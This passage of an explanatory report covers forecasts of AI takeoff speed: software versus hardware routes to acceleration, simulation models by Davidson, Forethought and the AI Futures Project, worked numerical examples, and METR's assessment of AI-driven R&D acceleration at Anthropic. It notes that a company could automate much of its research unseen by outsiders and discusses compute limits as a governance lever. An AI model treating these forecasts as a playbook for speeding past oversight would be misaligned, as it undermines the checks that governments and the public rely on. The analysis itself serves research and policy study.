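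They then apply OpenAI's spending forecast from 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would if past trends continued.

The slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. Suppose time horizons double every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone three doublings into the slow period arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings in arrives 42 months late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because a model reaches any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%.

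The delays could be even longer. Within the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, extra compute seemed to help slightly less at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very uncertain, because a slight effect estimated from sparse data changes it by five years.

The model's most important assumption is that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Allowing for human staff makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% rather than 50%. But the assumption rules out a software explosion, because even a million AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress. The forecasts therefore describe only the case where compute is a hard bottleneck and can't be used to judge how likely that case is.

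The relative delays are more useful than the dates, which are outdated. The dates are based on time horizons doubling every seven months, but Tadepalli's more recent figure is 131 days. Time horizons also grew faster after 2023 even though growth in world chip sales slowed from 6x to 2.5x a year. This doesn't refute the model, since the leading companies' own compute grew faster than the world's, but it is a reason not to treat slower growth in chip sales as proof that capabilities are growing more slowly too.

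### How the two routes differ

A software-driven acceleration begins when AI can do most or all AI research, and one company could start it on chips it already has. The hardware route starts in stages. The investment loop is already running, AI still has to learn to do chip research, and robots able to run a chip factory may be many years away. The software route could produce years of progress in months, then slow down as ideas run out or the available chips limit experiments. The hardware route starts near the existing pace and speeds up over years.

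Halting chip production would end the hardware route to acceleration, but the software route might continue if AI could already do the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) holds compute constant after full automation and estimates a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. That estimate assumes that AI labour can replace experiment compute fairly well (σ = 1), whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume that it can't replace compute at all. Disagreements about what a halt to chip production would achieve are therefore largely about σ.

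MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, as long as AI could do the work of human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if compute stopped growing and there were no software feedback loop. This claim is about technology in general, and it could be true even if AI itself improved slowly.

Restricting compute before full automation slows both routes. If software supplies between 41% and 59% of progress, a company two years away from full automation would need between three and a half and five years to get there without any growth in compute. After full automation, a limit on new chips would stop the hardware route but leave the software route with all the compute it already had. To slow that route, governments would also have to restrict how companies used their existing chips, for example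 by capping the share available for AI research and experiments.

They might not know they needed to. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their new systems internally, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify which measurements companies must report.

Hardware growth is much easier to observe than software progress. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Because these sites take a year or more to build, outsiders would usually see a hardware-driven acceleration coming. AI designing better chips inside Nvidia would be as hard to observe as AI improving software inside OpenAI, until the chips went on sale.

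The software route would also involve fewer participants, because it needs only chips and good algorithms, and a few companies have most of both. By the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, though they rent much of it to others. Customs and production data suggest that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Davidson and colleagues therefore think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, and that a single company might pull far ahead.

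Better chips would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies dominate parts of the supply chain. Building factories and power plants on a huge scale would favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states. The hardware route is therefore likely to spread power more widely, but it could favour countries that have little influence over AI software today.

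### One scenario, worked both ways

Suppose AI becomes able to do all AI research on 1 January 2028. Until then, algorithmic efficiency has grown 3x a year and compute 2.5x a year, so effective compute has grown 7.5x a year. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

In the software version, compute stops growing on that day. Software progress jumps to eight times its old pace, Forethought's median estimate of the initial speed-up. Because ideas get harder to find and experiments are limited, the pace then halves each year until it is back to normal in 2031.

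In the hardware version, software progress stays at its old pace, perhaps because AI researchers can do little without more experiments. Compute keeps growing 2.5x a year in 2028 and 2029 while companies design new chips and build factories. It then grows 4x in 2030, 6x in 2031, 10x in 2032, 16x in 2033 and 25x in 2034. The last column shows what happens if governments halt the growth of compute at the start of 2030. All figures in the table are total progress since the start of 2028, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

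| End of year | Software version | Hardware version | Hardware version, halted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2029 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2031 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 2032 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 2033 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 2034 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 4.7 |

A capability three years of ordinary progress beyond full automation arrives around September 2028 in the software version and around October 2030 in the hardware version. For a capability nine years beyond, the two dates are less than a year apart, and anything much further away arrives first in the hardware version. So two forecasters who choose different routes can disagree strongly about what AI will be able to do in 2029 but hardly at all about 2034.

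With the halt, the hardware version makes less than half as much progress by 2034. The halt doesn't affect the software version, which received no new compute even without it.

The chip figures are aggressive, implying a 600,000-fold increase in seven years, compared with about 600-fold at the old rate. That would require much better chips as well as many more of them. If chip production responded more slowly, the hardware version would take longer to catch up. If returns to research stayed high enough for software to keep accelerating, the hardware version might not catch up until software approached its physical limits.

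### How one route can lead to the other

The two versions leave out how the routes affect each other. Adding the second version's chip growth to the first version's software gains gives about 16 years of progress by the end of 2034, but this still treats the two as independent. More chips would let researchers run more experiments and look for algorithms that work only at larger scale. New chip designs would also make new software improvements possible. AI that had improved itself through software would, in turn, be better at designing chips, robots and factories.

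Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios for how progress could accelerate. In the gradual case, neither software nor chip research can sustain acceleration, so progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as AI and robots expand chip production. In the bumpy case, software improves quickly but slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold, and hardware growth drives acceleration later. During the lull, an observer might wrongly conclude that takeoff was over. In the rapid case, software improves a million-fold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and factories so much that hardware progress speeds up before software progress slows down.

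How much AI could shorten those delays is unknown. Davidson and colleagues note that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day, so nothing in physics requires the growth of computing hardware to take years. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and machines that make general-purpose chips might never copy themselves that quickly. The rapid case doesn't require growth nearly that fast. If better planning and robots cut the time to build a chip factory from, say, four years to one, hardware growth could speed up before the software burst ended. If construction still took four years, the bumpy case would be more likely.

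## Combining the parts into a forecast

The quantities in an estimate of takeoff speed affect one another. A larger AI workforce, for example, finds improvements sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Forecasters therefore use a simulation that calculates progress one step at a time and uses each result in the next step. Because nobody knows the inputs exactly, they run it many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. They estimate the probability that progress passes some threshold as the share of runs in which it does. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, can't correct for wrong ranges or equations.

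### Davidson's compute-centric model

Much of this work goes back to *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report written for Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There also has to be enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

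Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute developers need to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows, which depends on software, chip performance per dollar and spending.

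He reached his estimate in stages:

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more of the bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI gradually automating research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 years |
| The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

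Automation makes the largest difference. As effective compute grows in the simulation, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the economy. Output rises, companies invest part of it in chips and research, and effective compute grows faster. Allowing for uncertainty also shortens takeoff, because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if AI that can do everything is fairly easy to build, the distance to it can't be very large. Takeoff is shorter still if software and chip research are easier to automate than other work, because AI could then already do much of that research when takeoff begins.

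The median simulated takeoff lasted about three years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson widened this range to between 0.3 and 20 years to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out. The result depends most obviously on the 10,000-fold distance, for which he had only weak evidence from biology and machine learning.

Readers can test different inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and newer data change the results a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AI able to do all cognitive tasks in about 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Takeoff should also be shorter. Davidson's simple calculation assumed that effective compute would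 grow about threefold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in eight years. At tenfold a year, the rate he now uses, closing the gap would take four years even without help from AI.

Davidson focused less on what happens after full automation. In 2023 he guessed that AI would take less than a year to go from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them. His next model examined that period in more detail.

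### Simulating progress after full automation

Davidson and Houlden published this model with Forethought in August 2025. It starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Four inputs determine how software improves.

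The first is the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers who considered the same 900-fold increase expected AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software normally supplies half of all progress and hardware stays fixed, software progress must become 10 times as fast to reach that mean. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, they got 28 times. A simple economic formula gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

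The second input is the returns to research, *r*. Forethought starts with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to 4 to include post-training and the value of greater capability. It then lowers it to 1.7 because compute has stopped growing, and to 1.2 because some of the possible gains will already have been made by the time of full automation. The range is 0.4 to 3.6.

The third input, *p*, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the AI workforce doubles. It is low (0.3 at the median) because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and because they also need compute. Each doubling of software takes

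2^[*p* × (1/*r* − 1)]

times as long as the last. At the median values, that is about 3% less time, so progress accelerates only slowly after the initial jump. The formula assumes that σ is 1, so fixed compute never caps the effect of extra labour.

The fourth input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

### How the limit ends the acceleration

Forethought estimates the limit by comparing AI with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If developers need 10^28 to train the first AI that can automate research, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person. Forethought allows for a gap of between 100 and 1 million times.

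It then asks how much better than human learning could be:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and demonstrations | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human genetic variation, combined and extended | 3 to 10 times |
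| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

The first row comes from treating the brain like a language model. The brain has about 10^14 connections but receives only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, a network that size should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per connection, so a smaller network trained on more data could learn as much with far less computation.

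Multiplied together, the gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Matching human learning adds another 2 to 6 orders, for a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

These numbers are mostly guesswork, as Forethought acknowledges. The largest documented gain it found was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. But the exact distance to the limit matters less than one might expect, because progress stops accelerating long before software gets there. The simulation lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling of software, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1, and progress starts to slow, after software has covered a sixth of the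 distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, that is less than two orders of magnitude.

The steady decline in *r* is an assumption. Returns might collapse much earlier if further gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is close to its limit.

### What produces the 60% and 20% estimates

Forethought drew the first three inputs from log-uniform ranges, in which a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. It drew the distance to the limit uniformly between 6 and 16 years of progress. The results were:

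| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% for three years of total progress and 20% for ten. The initial speed-up alone would give almost the same figures. Three years of total progress equals six years of software progress, so at a constant pace, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to get there in one year. If the initial speed-up is log-uniform between 2 and 32, it has a 60% chance of exceeding 6. Ten years of total progress would require a speed-up of 20, and the chance of exceeding that is 17%. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

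The four-month figures depend much more on acceleration than the one-year figures do. Three years of progress in four months requires an average software speed-up of 18. Only 21% of the initial range is that high, but the simulation gave a 41% chance of that much progress. Someone who doubts that *r* exceeds 1 should therefore lower the four-month figures more than the one-year figures. Doubt that 900 times as much labour would make software progress eight times as fast is a reason to lower both.

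Forethought also tested two variants. The first required training runs to shorten as progress accelerated. This barely changed the results, which were 57% and 19%, compared with 56% and 17% in a matching set of runs without retraining. The requirement slows both the acceleration and the later deceleration. In the second variant, AI's contribution grew over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this variant started with a higher *r* and a more distant limit.

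### From AI 2027 to a model based on research judgement

AI 2027 originally used a different method. It listed milestones between an AI that could do all of a company's coding and superintelligence, and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next. It then divided these times by the speed-up AI would provide at each stage. It assumed values of *r* between about 1.6 and 2.8, at which each doubling of the speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. These high values produced the scenario's fast takeoff.

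In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that method with a model in which AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them. Once coding is fully automated, further gains in coding matter less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste can keep speeding up research on the same chips because it makes each experiment more valuable. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

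On the median assumptions, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as quickly as in AI 2027. The change comes mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

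Takeoff can still be fairly fast in this model because compute keeps growing. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute.

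In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group began to simulate the training runs that companies need before they benefit from new algorithms. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. However, unpublished early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to assume that taste improves slightly faster than he had thought. Another forecaster set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for further delays that nobody has thought of.

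The update also changed how the group predicts when takeoff will begin. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as productive today and would have to make them 20 times as productive to replace them. He subtracts 1 from these figures, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and expects the result to double every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 would then take about 21 months. This change affects the predicted date of full automation much more than the predicted speed of progress afterward.

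### Arguments for a slower takeoff

The models so far assume that a company can always speed up research by adding AI researchers, even if each one helps less than the last. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of engineers trying to improve a factory's robots. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test changes, then try again.

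AI research has similar sequences, since part of a training run has to wait for earlier calculations to finish. A million AI researchers also need ways to avoid duplicating work and to combine their results. Trammell calls these methods and tools "parallelization technology" and says that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology.

He distinguishes three cases. If these methods improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising, so an *r* above 1 isn't enough for an explosion.

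Nobody has measured which case applies. AIs doing research can share code, memories and logs instantly, so switching from people to AI may bring a large one-time gain. Smarter AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, the effect the AI Futures Project emphasises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

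Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to build it, which would delay a giant cluster expected in about 2030 until about 2035. This weakens forecasts that rely on growing compute, including the AI Futures model, but not Forethought's, which already assumes that compute will not grow.

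Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical still. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software explosion would produce more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is only about a year of AI progress at the recent pace.

| Model or argument | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | The final AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute |
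| Forethought | 57% chance of 3 years of progress in one | AI labour can substitute fairly well for experiment compute |
| AI 2027 | Each doubling of the speed-up takes about 30% less time | *r* is well above 1 |
| AI Futures Project | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding | Research taste usually improves too slowly to sustain acceleration alone |
| Trammell | An explosion may come later or not at all | Companies can use only so many researchers at once |

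The results aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense ends roughly where Forethought's simulation begins.

### A small forecast worked through

A simplified forecast can show how the inputs interact. Suppose software used to double every three months and supplied half of all progress, so a year of total progress equals eight software doublings. Here, as in Forethought's model, software doubles when it improves by as much as running twice as many AI researchers would. The forecast covers the first year after full automation on fixed chips, and uses these values:

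- Initial speed-up: software progress becomes 8 times as fast.
- Returns to research: *r* starts at 1.2 and *p* is 0.3. Each doubling of software slows progress by 16% because ideas get harder to find, and speeds it up by 23% once the AI researchers benefit from it. The slowdown grows as software approaches a limit 11 years of progress away.
- Compute cap: if ideas were no harder to find than at the start, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only 30 times as fast as before.
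- Retraining delay: the AI researchers improve only every two months, when the company finishes a new model.

In the first two months, software doubles 3.8 times, while its rate of improvement falls from 8 times its pace before automation to about 4 times. The new model raises the pace to about 9 times, after which it falls again. The next model would raise it to nearly 10 times, but the compute cap limits it to 7. After that, new models no longer help, and ideas keep getting harder to find. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 16 times, which is equal to two years of total progress. It is then improving only 1.5 times as fast as before automation. About 70% of the year's progress comes in the first six months.

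The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with and without the compute cap. The figures are years of total progress made in the first year.

| Change | With a cap of 30 | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Initial speed-up of 16 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| *r* of 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *r* of 2.4 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Limit 6 years of progress away | 1.9 | 2.7 |
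| Limit 16 years of progress away | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| New model every month | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| New model every six months | 1.8 | 1.9 |

*r* matters most in both columns. The cap greatly reduces the effect of the other inputs, because a faster start or quicker retraining only brings the company to the cap sooner. Lowering the cap to 10 cuts the progress made in the year to 1.4 years' worth. By Tadepalli's formula, research effort would face a similar cap if people still had to do a tenth of the work and nothing could replace that work. A limit on how many researchers can work together would have a similar effect, though better coordination could raise that limit.

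Software's distance from its ultimate limits makes little difference in the first year, although it would matter more over several years or with a high *r*. So it makes sense to spend more effort estimating *r* and the compute cap than estimating those limits.

The forecast simplifies how real research works. A shortage of compute would slow research gradually rather than impose a sudden cap, and some improvements would help the AI researchers without requiring a new model. If every improvement did so and there were no cap, the central result would be 4.4 years.

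### Mistakes to avoid

A forecaster can easily count the compute penalty twice. Forethought's *r* of 1.2 already includes reductions for fixed experiment compute and fixed hardware. Multiplying it by labour's share of research, say one half, gives 0.6 and wrongly implies that progress would slow down from the start. Without a cap, this mistake reduces the worked forecast from 3.1 years to 1.3. The multiplication is correct for an *r* that counts compute as part of research effort, such as Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. The worked forecast has a milder version of the same problem, because a forecaster who adds a cap should probably start with a somewhat higher *r*. Retraining time can also be counted twice, because Forethought's initial speed-up already allows for it.

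Treating *r* as constant distorts the forecast most when *r* is high. With *r* fixed at 2.4 and no cap, the worked forecast gives about 30 years of progress in the first year instead of 8.9, which takes software far beyond its assumed limit. The AI 2027 forecasters made a related mistake about the years before full automation by assuming that if AI doubled research effort, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though ideas would get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering their estimates of how much early AI helps research moved their predicted date for automated coding about two years later.

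Finally, software years are easy to confuse with years of total progress. Forethought's three years measure total progress, and reaching them requires a sixfold speed-up. Someone who read them as software years would think a threefold speed-up was enough. About 85% of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up lies above 3, but only 60% lies above 6.

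## Checking the estimate against measured acceleration

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so forecasters can't test their models of what happens afterwards. But they can check whether the same assumptions about labour, compute and returns explain how fast AI is improving now. For most of 2026 they had to rely on public benchmark scores and what AI companies chose to publish. In November, METR published much better evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's internal data.

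### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did about as much work as two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient training had become. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

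The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few test results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so the two sets of ECI scores aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

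METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though they disagreed among themselves. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, METR considered such an acceleration surprising. Because research has diminishing returns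 and depends on growing compute, METR would have expected an acceleration to require a large increase in some other input.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version showed progress at around twice the old rate, but Bot Mutiny gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

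The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On an index that used to rise by 10 points a year, a gain of 19 points could be 14 points from a faster trend and 5 from the jump. The jump wouldn't repeat, so the next year's gain would be 14 points.

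Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders can't evaluate the unpublished evidence. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate also fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison would understate its recent progress. If Anthropic was partly catching up with other companies, its speed-up also exaggerates how much the whole field has accelerated.

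These figures come mostly from tasks that a program or another AI can grade. METR doesn't know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. It also sees some signs that its index understates progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to produce results on famous open problems. The public evidence is good enough to show that Anthropic has sped up, but not to distinguish well between a 1.4-fold speed-up and a twofold one.

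### What the public ECI trend shows

Epoch AI's public index shows a much smaller recent change. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the frontier's recent pace was only about 1.1 times the trend. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace, the best score would have risen by about 30 points over those 13 months.

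This doesn't contradict METR, because the public trend leaves out unreleased models and follows the best model from any company, so it barely changes when one company catches up with the leader. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out. The public trend is still a reason not to apply METR's twofold figure to the whole industry.

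The public index also shows that progress can accelerate this much without AI doing much of the research. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI agents did little research in 2024, so most of that speed-up must have come from something else, most likely reasoning models. Faster-rising scores are therefore not enough to show that AI caused the more recent acceleration at Anthropic.

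### How METR ruled out compute and credited AI

Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period, and more compute normally produces better models. But growth at a constant rate explains only a steady pace of progress, so compute would have to grow faster than before to speed progress up. METR, which had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of its work, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

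A rough calculation supports this conclusion for the larger estimates. Suppose training compute used to grow 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grew 15x. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 15², or 225x, in a year. If efficiency still grew 3x, training compute would have had to grow 75x. A 1.4x speed-up would require training compute to grow only about 15x, which is harder for outsiders to rule out. METR's claim also doesn't cover the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments and for running AI researchers.

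METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these explained why it lasted. The acceleration also began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. In interviews, researchers said that AI had greatly sped up their areas. One said that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

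The argument from persistence is weaker than it sounds. The faster ECI trend that began in 2024 lasted more than a year, so a new training method can evidently keep producing gains for a long time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said it was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. Anthropic added that its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

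If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, or 1.3 if it caused only half of the increase. Treating the full twofold speed-up as AI's contribution therefore overstates that contribution, even on METR's own central estimates.

Anthropic staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In METR's own survey of technical staff, respondents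 reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

METR tentatively finds that a lack of data, algorithmic progress, training compute or experiment compute won't prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This makes a sudden halt seem less likely, but a bottleneck could still slow research considerably, so the finding doesn't show that each new model will speed up research as much as the last one did.

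### What the redactions hide

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. But readers can't fully examine the reasoning behind the 80% estimate or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

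Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster too. This is a plausible reason to withhold details of training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding summary figures, such as AI's estimated effect in each area of research, which would help forecasters a great deal and competitors much less.

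Even publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. But METR took no payment for the assessment and says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the published scores alone would justify.

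### What a doubling implies about software

If compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to much more than double for total progress to double. For example, if software supplied 40% of earlier progress, it has to advance 1 + 1/0.4, or 3.5, times as fast. The table gives the software speed-up for this and other cases, and the increase in research labour needed to achieve it under Greenblatt's rule for fixed compute (labour^0.55). The table assumes that software progress rises in proportion to research effort and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

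| Total speed-up | Software speed-up, 40% share | Labour needed | Software speed-up, 60% share | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8x | 1.5 | 2.1x |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.5x | 1.7 | 2.5x |
| 2 | 3.5 | 9.7x | 2.7 | 5.9x |
| 3 | 6.0 | 26x | 4.3 | 14x |

Kwa's central guess was that AI multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. By the same rule, this would make total progress about 1.3 times as fast if software's share is 40%, or 1.4 times if it is 60%. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and now says he was seriously wrong. A speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4 therefore fits the earlier estimates of research effort well, but METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with them.

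Several things could explain the difference. AI may have become much more useful between the spring and October. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the labour gain would have to be about 7-fold with a 40% software share or 5-fold with a 60% share. Faster growth in experiment compute may have helped too. AI may have chosen better experiments as well as adding labour. The true speed-up may also be below 2.

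The answer affects forecasts of progress after full automation. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. A 3.5-fold gain in software progress would rule out an elasticity of 0.5 unless experiment compute had also grown faster. With an elasticity of 0.67, the cap is fourfold, and reaching 3.5 would take about 200 times as much labour. Nobody claims Anthropic has that much. If total progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software progress need only have doubled, which an elasticity of 0.67 allows with about six times the labour. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against the strictest compute bottlenecks, but the lower estimates are not.

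### Anthropic's own threshold

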